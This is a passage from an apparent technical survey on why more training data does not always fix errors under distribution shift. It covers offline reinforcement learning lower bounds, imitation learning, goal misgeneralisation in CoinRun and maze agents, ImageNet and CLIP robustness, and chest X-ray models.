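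Taking the maximum tends to give an overestimate even if the guesses are right on average. Suppose the guess for B is equally likely to be 1.5 or −1.5, which averages to the true value of 0. The highest value at the junction is then 1.5 half the time and 1 the other half, so it averages 1.25. With ten such untried actions and independent guesses, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one guess is 1.5.

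An agent that acts on its estimates will discover this kind of overestimate because it will try the overestimated action. Underestimates are more persistent. If B were worth 2 but the agent's estimate were 0.5, an agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would keep choosing A, and its on-policy data would never include B, however long it ran. The quicker engine repair that no technician tries stays out of the data in the same way. Deliberate exploration is the remedy in both cases.

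### Pessimism

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of records and cannot try B. Many methods therefore use pessimism, which replaces each estimate with a lower limit by subtracting a penalty that is larger where there are fewer relevant records. If rewards cannot be negative, the lower limit is 0 for B and just under 1 for A, so the robot takes A.

The guarantee for pessimism has a short proof. Suppose each policy's lower limit really is at or below its true value, and call the difference between them the policy's gap. The learner chooses the policy with the highest lower limit, so

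value of chosen policy ≥ its lower limit ≥ lower limit of best policy = value of best policy − gap of best policy

The loss is therefore no larger than the gap of the best policy, and poor knowledge of the other policies does no harm. The record only has to cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit, a condition known as single-policy coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes the related point that no amount of data reveals the value of a state missing from the record, but the data can still determine the value of the best policy if that policy visits only recorded states.

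Pessimism guards against overestimates but can lead to missed opportunities. If B were worth 2, the pessimistic robot would take A forever and earn 1 less than it could on every trip. No offline method could rule this out from the records alone, because they would be the same whether B was worth 0 or 2.

### When no number of records is enough

Guarantees for offline learning depend on coverage, meaning which situations the recorded data contain, and also require conditions on the class of value functions. Realizability, the usual assumption in ordinary prediction, means that the class contains the true value function. Completeness, a stronger condition, means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer class can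 violate completeness more severely, so a more flexible model does not necessarily come closer to meeting the conditions for the guarantee.

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives a two-state counterexample to the claim that realizability and good coverage are enough without completeness. The first state gives no reward and leads to the second, which gives a reward of r at every step and leads back to itself. The data contain only the first state. The learner knows that the first state's value is γθ and the second's is θ, but doesn't know θ.

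In ordinary prediction, one noise-free record from the first state would be enough to determine θ. Here the record contains only the immediate reward of zero, and the value to be learned also depends on the second state. The Bellman equation for the first state is γθ = 0 + γθ, which is true for every θ. With γ = 0.9 and r between 0 and 1, the first state's value could be anything from 0 to 9, and infinitely many copies of the record would not narrow that range.

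The record still passes the usual test for feature coverage, which checks whether the recorded features are enough to determine the parameters of a linear model. A single feature equal to 0.9 easily meets this condition. Passing the test is sufficient for linear regression, but the test does not check whether the record includes the states where the rewards occur. In an extended version of the example, the learner chooses between two actions that both give no reward at first and lead to different unrecorded states. The learner then cannot choose well even with infinite data, although visiting each of those states once would show which action is better.

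### When the number is finite but impractical

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, had earlier studied tasks with a fixed number of steps, T. In their construction, the values are linear in d features, and the record covers all the features equally, which is the best coverage possible. At each step, one state is missing from the record. Its features are a combination of the recorded states' features, so a linear model determines its value, but that value is √(d/2) times as large as theirs.

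The multiplication repeats at every step. With d = 20 and T = 10, an average reward of 0.00001 at the last step makes the policy worth 1 at the start, while an average reward of 0 makes it worth 0. The recorded rewards are 0 at every earlier step and either 1 or −1 at the last one. To tell the two cases apart, the learner has to detect a difference of 0.00001 in the average last-step reward. This takes on the order of (d/2)ᵀ records, which is ten billion for T = 10 and 10²⁰ for T = 20.

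This error is random by the definitions used for surveys and predictors. Least squares gives an unbiased estimate in these problems, and its variance falls as the record grows, but the variance starts so large that the reduction makes no practical difference. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives a single construction in which the number of records needed is at least exponential and can become infinite, depending on how well the records are assumed to cover the features.

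Wang and colleagues also identify cases that need far fewer records, where the number grows only polynomially. These include single-step tasks, classes that satisfy completeness, learners that can run the policy and observe its total reward, and problems where the shift between the recorded data and the policy is small. Their bound for least squares contains one factor per step for the size of the shift. Over twenty steps, a factor of 1.05 multiplies the bound by about 2.7, while a factor of 2 multiplies it by more than a million.

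Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that better coverage of the missing states is not enough either, even when the data meet the standard requirement, concentrability. This requires that no pair of state and action be more than C times as common under any policy, at any step, as in the record. In their construction, C is at most 16 and the learner only has to decide between two candidate value functions.

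The agent first chooses between a safe action of known value and a risky one, which leads to one of many intermediate states that may then lead to a prize. The record also contains intermediate states that no policy can reach, and nothing marks them as unreachable. In one version of the problem, half of the intermediate states are reachable, and each of those leads to the prize 25% of the time. In the other, a quarter are reachable, and each of those leads to the prize 50% of the time. In both versions, 12.5% of the records from intermediate states end in the prize, but the safe action is better in the first and the risky one is better in the second.

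To tell the versions apart, the learner needs records that share an intermediate state, and these are rare when there are many states. The number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. If 100 yes-or-no variables describe a state, there are about 10³⁰ states, and the learner needs at least on the order of ten billion records. With finitely many states and actions, the number needed is still finite, because concentrability guarantees that unlimited data would identify the right policy.

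The problem is difficult because the data mixes reachable states with unreachable ones. If it contained only reachable states, the learner could count how often they led to the prize. Broader data therefore doesn't always help, since records of irrelevant situations can make the relevant ones hard to identify. An agent that could act would not have this problem, because it could take the risky action a few dozen times and see how often it led to the prize.

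A second theorem in the same paper drops the unreachable states, which might seem artificial, and covers only records produced by policies acting in the environment. The number of records must still grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with C or with the effective length of the task. Both theorems are worst-case results, so they do not show how often practical problems have this structure.

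### Value functions that are only approximately right

The lower bounds for offline learning assume that the class contains the true value function. If the class only comes within ε of that function, part of the error is permanent, and shift can amplify it as it does in regression. Amortila and colleagues developed disagreement-based regression, which limits this amplification for predictors, and applied the same method to reinforcement learning. They assume that some function in the class nearly satisfies the Bellman equation and that every Bellman update stays within ε of the class at every state and action.

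Even with unlimited data, the guarantee for a standard offline method allows a loss of up to ε√C / (1 − γ), up to a constant factor. Replacing the method's least-squares step with disagreement-based regression lowers this bound to ε / (1 − γ). For ε = 0.01, C = 400 and γ = 0.9, the bound falls from 2 to 0.1, ignoring the constant, when the total reward is at most 10. The new method has the same computational problem here as it does in regression.

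Whether such an improvement is possible depends on the kind of coverage. Concentrability compares how often states and actions occur in the recorded data with how often they occur under other policies. A weaker condition compares only how large the errors of functions in the class are on the recorded data and under other policies. Earlier lower bounds imply that no method can avoid the amplified error if only the weaker condition holds.

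Amortila and colleagues proved a similar result for an agent that collects its own data. Their condition, coverability, requires that some distribution over states and actions covers every policy well, but the agent need not be given that distribution. Interaction therefore does not remove the error that comes from the model class, because the agent may be unable to represent an action's value no matter how many times it observes the outcome.

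The direct remedy for errors caused by missing records is to try the action, but exploration can stop data collection even when it injures nobody. Gazi and colleagues discuss health apps that learn when to send notifications. If the notifications come at bad times, users may delete the app, which then collects no more data from them.

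## Experiments with reinforcement learning and imitation agents

Experiments can show whether ordinary agents make the errors that the proofs describe. Most use simulators, in which researchers can change one feature of the training data, retrain the agent and measure the reward it earns.

### Learning from another agent's records

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes an early test of offline reinforcement learning, in which agents were trained on records that other agents had gathered. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The agents used DDPG, a standard method at the time, in which one network estimates the value of each action and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. In principle, DDPG can learn from data gathered by any policy.

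The experiment used three kinds of record:

- everything an agent did in a million steps of training, with a lot of random variation in its actions so that the data covered many situations
- the records of an agent that was training at the same time, which both agents learned from as they arrived
- a million steps by an agent that had already learned the task

In all three cases, the offline learner performed much worse than the agent that gathered the data. The simultaneous training is the most informative case because both learners used the same algorithm and data, and only one of them chose the actions. The offline learner performed far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable.

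Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the gap to extrapolation error, unrealistic value estimates for actions that are missing from the data. The watching learner could not correct these estimates by trying the actions. Even with the trained agent's records, it soon preferred actions that the trained agent had not taken. The experiment did not vary the size of the record, so it does not show how the gap would change with more data. But a shortage of data cannot explain why two learners with the same data performed so differently.

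Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, keeps the learner close to recorded actions. One network learns to propose actions like those recorded in similar states, and a second adjusts each proposal within a narrow range. The learner then takes the proposal with the highest estimated value. The method is close to behaviour cloning when there is a single proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary value learning when there are many proposals and unlimited adjustment. For problems with finitely many states and no randomness, they proved that a simple version does at least as well as the policy that gathered the data, starting from any recorded state, provided the data consist of complete runs.

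On Hopper and other simulated robots, the method matched or beat the data-gathering agent every time, although plain cloning did better on the trained agent's records. The method even did much better than the agent it learned from when the data was deliberately poor. That data covered 100,000 steps in which a trained agent acted at random 30% of the time and imprecisely the rest of the time. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar results on Atari video games. Existing methods did worse than the policy that gathered the data, and a version of the batch-constrained method did best.

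*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the kind of data while keeping the amount fixed for each task. The experimenters built 150 datasets from six simple games and control tasks, using random, expert, mixed and noisy behaviour as well as complete training histories. They then ran nine algorithms five times on each dataset (6,750 runs). Ordinary value learning needed datasets that covered many states and actions, while behaviour cloning needed datasets with high rewards. Methods that stayed close to the recorded behaviour did well with either kind.

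Broad coverage thus helped ordinary value learning here, although it had not prevented DDPG from failing on Hopper. This is probably because these tasks had only a few possible actions, which a dataset can cover, while Hopper's actions are continuous, so no dataset contains them all. The 2021 scores are also somewhat inflated, because the experimenters tested each policy in the simulator at intervals during training and reported the best result, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do.

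### When acting does not correct the error

Even an agent that gathers its own data may not correct its mistakes. Aviral Kumar and Abhishek Gupta explain why in the Robohub article *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), based on a paper they wrote with Sergey Levine. In a one-step task, the agent takes the action it overrates, sees the true reward and corrects its estimate. They call this corrective feedback. In a longer task, the Bellman update also uses the estimated value of the next state. If that estimate is wrong, repeating the current step only makes the agent learn the wrong value more precisely.

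Their example is a tree of seven states in which the agent starts at the root and moves towards the leaves. The values at the leaves have to be right first, because all the others depend on them. But on-policy data contain each leaf less often than the root. If the agent chose between two branches at random, it would reach each of the four leaves on a quarter of its runs. The network also treats some leaves as similar to other states, so updates to those states can undo what it learns about the leaves. Updating the same network level by level, from the leaves to the root, easily gives the right values.

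Kumar and colleagues also tracked the distance between estimated and true values during training. In one experiment, they removed sampling error by using unlimited on-policy data. The distance fell quickly and then levelled off well above zero, so the remaining error was systematic. In another experiment, the algorithm received every possible transition and still had trouble learning when rewards were rare or noisy, so a lack of exploration was not the cause.

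Their method, DisCor, changes the learning rule by giving less weight to records whose targets are probably wrong. The weight of a record is proportional to

exp(−γ × estimated error at the next state / τ)

where γ is the discount factor and τ controls how strongly the method reacts to errors. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, a record that leads to a state with an estimated error of 2 gets about a sixth of the weight of one that leads to a state with no error. The true errors are unknown, so DisCor estimates them from the inconsistencies that have accumulated between successive value estimates.

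On six simulated robot-arm tasks, success rates were about 50% higher on average with DisCor than with soft actor-critic, the standard method it modified. DisCor changes only the weights on data in the agent's memory, so the improvement suggests that soft actor-critic was not using all the information it had. However, the agents were still learning from their own experience, and a better policy gathers better data, so part of the improvement may have come from better data.

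### Imitators that follow the wrong cue

An imitation learner can also do worse when it receives more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a human driver, the light is an excellent predictor of braking. A model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, and so never start braking for a pedestrian. Hiding the dashboard prevents this error because the model then has to learn when to brake from the road.

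To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators with and without a record of the previous action in their inputs, using five control tasks and video games. All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the rewards of imitators without the record approached the expert's, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the record predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

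De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and co-authors, which tested two driving models in a realistic video game. Only one of the models could see the car's recent path.

| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
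| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The number of collisions varied a lot between runs, but the model with the higher prediction error did better on all the driving results. A developer who chose between these models by their accuracy on recorded driving would have picked the one that drove worse.

De Haan and colleagues corrected the mistake by training a single network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then running it with different subsets and comparing the total rewards. With 30 input features there are about a billion subsets, so instead of trying each one, they used the results to fit a score to each feature and favoured subsets with high scores. On two control tasks, a few tens of runs were enough to identify the misleading cue. The demonstrations stayed the same throughout, and the missing information came from watching what happened when the learner acted.

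The method worked only if its inputs separated the misleading cue from the useful information. Asking an expert about selected situations worked on the control tasks but not on the video games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also points out that de Haan and colleagues inserted the cue by hand. It studies the common case in which a learner can work out the previous action from a series of observations, and proposes a remedy that requires no trials in the environment.

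### Robots that learn from corrections

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) keep a large trained robot-control model unchanged and train a small network to correct its actions. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over. The small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the large model's action, and the robot adds this correction to the large model's action.

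Giving the small network the large model's action as an input can make the small network useless. Suppose the large model would move a joint to 10 degrees and the operator moves it to 12, so the right correction is 2. If the small network receives the 10 as an input, it can learn the operator's 12 from the camera images and subtract 10. Adding this correction to the large model's action gives 12 whatever the large model does, so the small network has to learn the whole task from a few corrections. Guo and colleagues therefore removed this input and kept only the size of the large model's movement.

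In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the small network lowered the success rate to 40% when the network received the large model's action as input, and raised it to 95% when it did not. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction with this input is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. Cloning can succeed with enough demonstrations, so the proof does not establish an error floor, although they say that "no amount of data removes" the shortcut. In practice, a small network has too few corrections to learn from.

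They also tested a real robot arm on inserting three types of plug into sockets. The large model, which had trained on five hours of demonstrations, succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts. Retraining it with two hours of corrections added to its data gave 6 successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training the separate correction network on the same two hours gave 16. The corrections were relevant in both cases, but how much they helped depended on the learning method.

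The simulated tests also provide some evidence for broad training. Guo and colleagues chose tasks on which a specialised robot model did especially badly when the camera or the robot's starting position changed. On one of these tasks, putting a mug into a microwave, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that they did not retrain, succeeded 94.8% of the time. Describing the operator's corrections in its prompt raised this to 99.6%. On another task, attaching a camera to a tripod, adding corrections raised its success rate from 0% to 50%. Broad training had therefore removed most of the failures on the first task, but the second still required information from where the robot was used.

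### Demonstrations from the wrong mix of situations

Demonstrations can all be correct and still cover situations in the wrong proportions. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on a maze called Four Rooms and on simulated robots. They kept the expert's actions the same but changed how often each situation appeared in the data. In one version of the maze, they raised the share of demonstrations from the third room from 8.9% to 40%. A simple model then copied the expert correctly in 26 of that room's 27 positions but made more mistakes elsewhere.

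Their method first looks for the mix of situations in which a plain clone makes the most mistakes. It considers only mixes that some policy could produce and that are not too far from the data. It then retrains the model with more weight on those situations. In the table below, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Main source of demonstrations | Plain cloning | Reweighted cloning |
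|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | Room 3 | 88.5 | 95.0 |
| Hopper | Early in each run | 31.0 | 45.6 |
| Hopper | Late in each run | 26.8 | 34.7 |
| Walker | Early in each run | 61.5 | 84.3 |
| Walker | Late in each run | 8.1 | 48.2 |
| Half-cheetah | Early in each run | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| Half-cheetah | Late in each run | 2.4 | 5.7 |

Demonstrations from late in the run were much less useful for two of the three robots, probably because a robot that falls over at the start never reaches the later situations it has learned to handle. Reweighting helped the walker a great deal but did little for the half-cheetah, whose late demonstrations contained few examples of how to start.

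The maze results also depend on the choice of model. Seo and colleagues chose one that could not easily fit the expert everywhere, because the mix of situations would have mattered much less with a model that could. When they built datasets from short segments of the expert's runs, the reweighted method's score rose steadily with the number of segments, so some of the remaining error was random.

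### The coin at the end of the level

In the experiments described so far, the agents did their tasks badly. An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation. Its best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end.

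When the coin was then put in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Running to the right and collecting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals, and more levels of the same kind would not have changed that.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000, greatly improved the result, and doing so in more levels improved it further. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. The 100,000 levels already varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, but that variety did not help the agents tell the coin from the end of the level.

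The part of each agent that estimated values and the part that chose actions had learned different wrong goals. The network that estimated values rated positions next to the end wall highest, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the agents ran straight through it in all 114 cases, because the part that chose actions had learned to go right.

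How much variety an agent needs depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level, and the agent collected coins anywhere in the level. In a maze where the reward was cheese, Langosco and colleagues started with the cheese in a single corner and widened the area where it could appear. Performance improved as the area grew, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

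### Randomised simulation

A standard way to provide such variety is domain randomisation, in which the developer trains the agent on simulated environments drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It can fail if environments that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one are too rare, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They built three maze games in which a wrong goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese normally is, usually earned as much as the right one. They varied the share of levels that distinguished the two goals, from 0.001% to 10%.

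In two of the games, agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. Training for much longer helped only slightly in that game.

Rare levels contribute little to the average reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behaviour on only 1% of levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore end with either goal. This is not a strict error floor, because perfect optimisation would in principle find the right goal however small that percentage, as long as it is above zero, but actual training runs do not optimise perfectly.

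Abdel Sadek and colleagues then chose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent earns. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method keeps selecting those levels. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of levels were informative. The strongest version worked in all three games with any share of informative levels above zero, down to 0.001%, but it needed the exact best reward for each maze, which is rarely known in real tasks. With a rougher estimate of regret, the same method did worse than choosing levels at random in the most complex game.

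Selecting levels cannot help if none of them are informative. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the training program edit levels in ways that could move the cheese away from the corner, the agents could learn the right goal even when no starting level was informative. All these methods also need a reward that is correct in the unusual levels. Randomised simulation can therefore remove this failure completely if it varies the feature that separates the two goals and does so often enough.

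### Goals that survive retraining

Developers often train an agent on one goal and later retrain it on another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of the first goal after retraining. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned only one goal, and the other 96 learned a second goal after the first. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

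The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first training stage often survived the second, even when the two goals had no colour or shape in common. When the goals shared a feature, the agent relied more on that feature and learned less about the new one, so reversing the order of training could change its final preferences considerably.

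Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent follows therefore depends on the details of the objects and the training. Brown and Young could still predict much of an agent's behaviour in new mazes from its training history, using a model with only a few variables.

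The surviving preferences are not necessarily mistakes, because training had not specified what the agents should do when two objects appeared together. In these 96 training sequences, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent could keep its old preference without penalty.

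## Experiments with image and language models: what scale removes

Image and language models learn from millions or billions of examples, far more than the maze agents and simulated robots do, so they provide the best evidence on whether a larger training set closes the performance gap between familiar and shifted data.

### A second ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes, and for about a decade researchers measured progress in image recognition by accuracy on its test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took the photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the annotators the same instructions. They also built a new 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a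 collection of very small images in ten classes.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes:

- chance differences in which photographs entered the new test set
- years of adjusting models to the old test images
- a systematic difference between the old and new photographs

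With 10,000 photographs, chance can shift accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction. If the models had been tuned too closely to the old test, the newest ones should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The remaining explanation was a systematic difference between the two sets of photographs.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to how Recht and colleagues had chosen the new photographs. They had tried to match the difficulty of the old test by asking annotators whether each photograph showed the named object, then choosing new photographs with a similar share of yes votes. These shares were noisy because each photograph received only about ten votes.

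Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles have the same record, but the fair coins will land heads only half the time in later flips. Similarly, some of the new photographs had received more yes votes than they usually would. When 40 annotators judged each photograph again, yes votes averaged 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones.

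After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop. About 70% of the drop therefore came from photographs that people also found less clear. Random error in the votes had become a systematic error in the test set. Collecting more votes per photograph would have reduced this error, but adding more photographs would not.

### More images from the same source

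Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 models under 213 test conditions. A model's accuracy on the standard test largely predicted its accuracy on shifted photographs. They therefore measured how far each model departed from that prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy predicted from the standard test

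The prediction comes from a line fitted to models trained on ordinary ImageNet. Recht and colleagues' own line, for example, is

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 80% on the old test should score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

Taori and colleagues then trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, from half of the images down to a thirty-second. Training on more images from the old source reduced error on both the standard and the shifted test, but the models stayed on the same line, so the gap between the tests narrowed only slowly. On that line, raising standard accuracy from 60% to 80% narrows the gap from 13.6 points to 11.4.

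Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and its effect was uneven. In the best case, it cut the drop on the new ImageNet test from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model, trained on 300 times as many images as usual, showed no benefit. Gains were much larger on some other shifts, reaching 29 points on a test of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

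### Why CLIP was more robust

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6 points on the new ImageNet test, while most ImageNet models lost about 12. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs from the web. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests several possible reasons for the smaller drop, including the captions, the size of the training set and its make-up.

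To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original web text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their text and another to predict their class labels. Both networks roughly followed the line for ordinary ImageNet models, so captions alone did not make a model robust.

They also tried the reverse with 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. They searched the captions for class names, used the matches as labels, and trained a network with no language component. It performed as well as a network trained with CLIP's method on the same photographs. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the variety of its training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers collect varied images without paying people to sort them into classes.

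The evidence against size as a cause is weaker. Fang and colleagues relied on the experiments with subsets of ImageNet, which contained at most about a million images. Taori and colleagues had themselves suggested that size might begin to matter only in much larger sets, once accuracy on the original test is close to its maximum. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, a 2023 follow-up, still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

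### Billions of examples

More recent experiments suggest that model design matters too. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compared two designs, openCLIP and openMaMMUT, trained on the same collection of 1.4 billion image-text pairs. As computation grew, openMaMMUT's average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet improved faster than openCLIP's. The comparison measured accuracy rather than effective robustness, so openMaMMUT may just have become better at recognising images in general.

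The largest training sets help most with rare content. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that scores on many common benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western culture, hardly improved at 100 billion examples. Scores on tests of cultural diversity and of languages with little text online improved more. This fits the proofs about predictors, in which more data help with rare inputs but not with missing ones. A concept that appears once in a million examples appears about 100,000 times in 100 billion. Filtering the data for quality, for example with CLIP, can remove some of this rare material.

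Even broadly trained models remain vulnerable to unusual combinations of familiar things. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) starts with a simple caption, such as one for a dragonfly photo. A language model adds details, perhaps a teacup for the dragonfly to sit on, and a filter removes implausible captions. An image generator then draws the scenes, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there. The method keeps the remaining image that ResNet-50, a fairly weak classifier, handles worst. It can repeat these steps twice more, adding a detail each time.

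Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification. In a similar test with questions about images, it fell by about 23% for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Images chosen because they were hard for the weak model were also hard for stronger models with different designs and training methods. The models therefore share some weaknesses, which are unlikely to come from chance in any one training run. The size of these drops is weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary use, because the program searches for difficult images and all of them are synthetic.

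### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Added data can also introduce a new error. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays from four large collections. They compared models trained on X-rays from one hospital with models trained on X-rays from two, and tested both on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's X-rays therefore made the training data more like the test data.

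They divided the test X-rays into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies. Adding the second hospital reduced this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When they kept the total number of X-rays the same, adding the hospital reduced it in 51% of comparisons, so some of the benefit in the other cases came from the larger sample.

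Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to a false cue, the hospital an X-ray came from. In the combined data, about 6.8% of X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with 1.3% from the other. Scanners leave marks that let a network tell the hospitals apart, and a network that relies on these marks will tend to miss pneumonia at the second hospital and overdiagnose it at the first.

The results fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 cases where performance fell, accuracy rose on X-rays where the hospital was a helpful cue and fell on the others. Adding data from a second hospital rarely improved worst-group accuracy for pneumonia, which is hard to detect, but almost always improved it for an enlarged heart, which is easier to see.

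Whether using the cue counts as an error depends partly on the measure. If the hospitals keep the same rates of disease, knowing which one an X-ray came from can improve average accuracy. But relying on the cue still harms patients whose condition is unusual for their hospital, and it may cause errors at every hospital if the rates change.

One remedy is to discard X-rays until the disease is equally common in both hospitals' data. Compton and colleagues found that this often helped, but sometimes training on the balanced data gave a worse result than training on either one hospital's data or the unbalanced data from both.

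### A small amount of foreign data can help

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed that adding a small amount of out-of-distribution data can reduce error, while adding a large amount of the same kind of data can increase it. Their simplest example is a classifier that separates two classes with a cut-off halfway between the class averages.

Suppose the measurements in each class have a standard deviation of 10. The developer has 100 records from the place of use, half from each class, and adds records from elsewhere that are all 1.5 too high. The expected squared error of the cut-off is then

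(1.5 × share of outside records)² + 100 / total number of records

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

| Outside records added | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 900 | 1.82 | 0.10 | 1.92 |

The first 25 outside records reduce the variance by more than they add in bias. With 900, the cut-off is worse than with none, and the error approaches 2.25 as the number of outside records grows.

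Neural networks behaved the same way in several experiments. In one, a network had to tell birds from cats, and the outside data were rotated pictures of birds and cats. Adding slightly rotated pictures steadily reduced the error on upright ones. Pictures rotated by 60 or 135 degrees helped in small numbers but increased the error when they outnumbered upright ones 20 to 1. Sketches had a similar effect on a network that had to recognise photographs.

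The pattern was weaker or absent when the developer already had many examples from the setting where the model would be used. It also did not appear when De Silva and colleagues added ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. Every addition reduced the error, although by less than the same number of CIFAR-10 pictures would have. Outside data are therefore most likely to do harm when they differ a lot from a small local sample and greatly outnumber it.

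A developer who knows which records come from outside can prevent the harm and keep the benefit by giving those records a suitable lower weight. Otherwise, the usual techniques may not be enough. In an experiment with 100 pictures of birds and cats and a growing number of pictures of ships and trucks, neither pre-training nor artificially varied pictures stopped the error from rising.

### Removing false cues

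Developers can sometimes find the affected examples without knowing the cue. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used Waterbirds, a standard test in which most training pictures show water birds against water and land birds against land. A trained network classifies these typical pictures by a shared rule but fits the exceptions individually, so a small, fixed change to the input changes the network's answer much more often for the exceptions.

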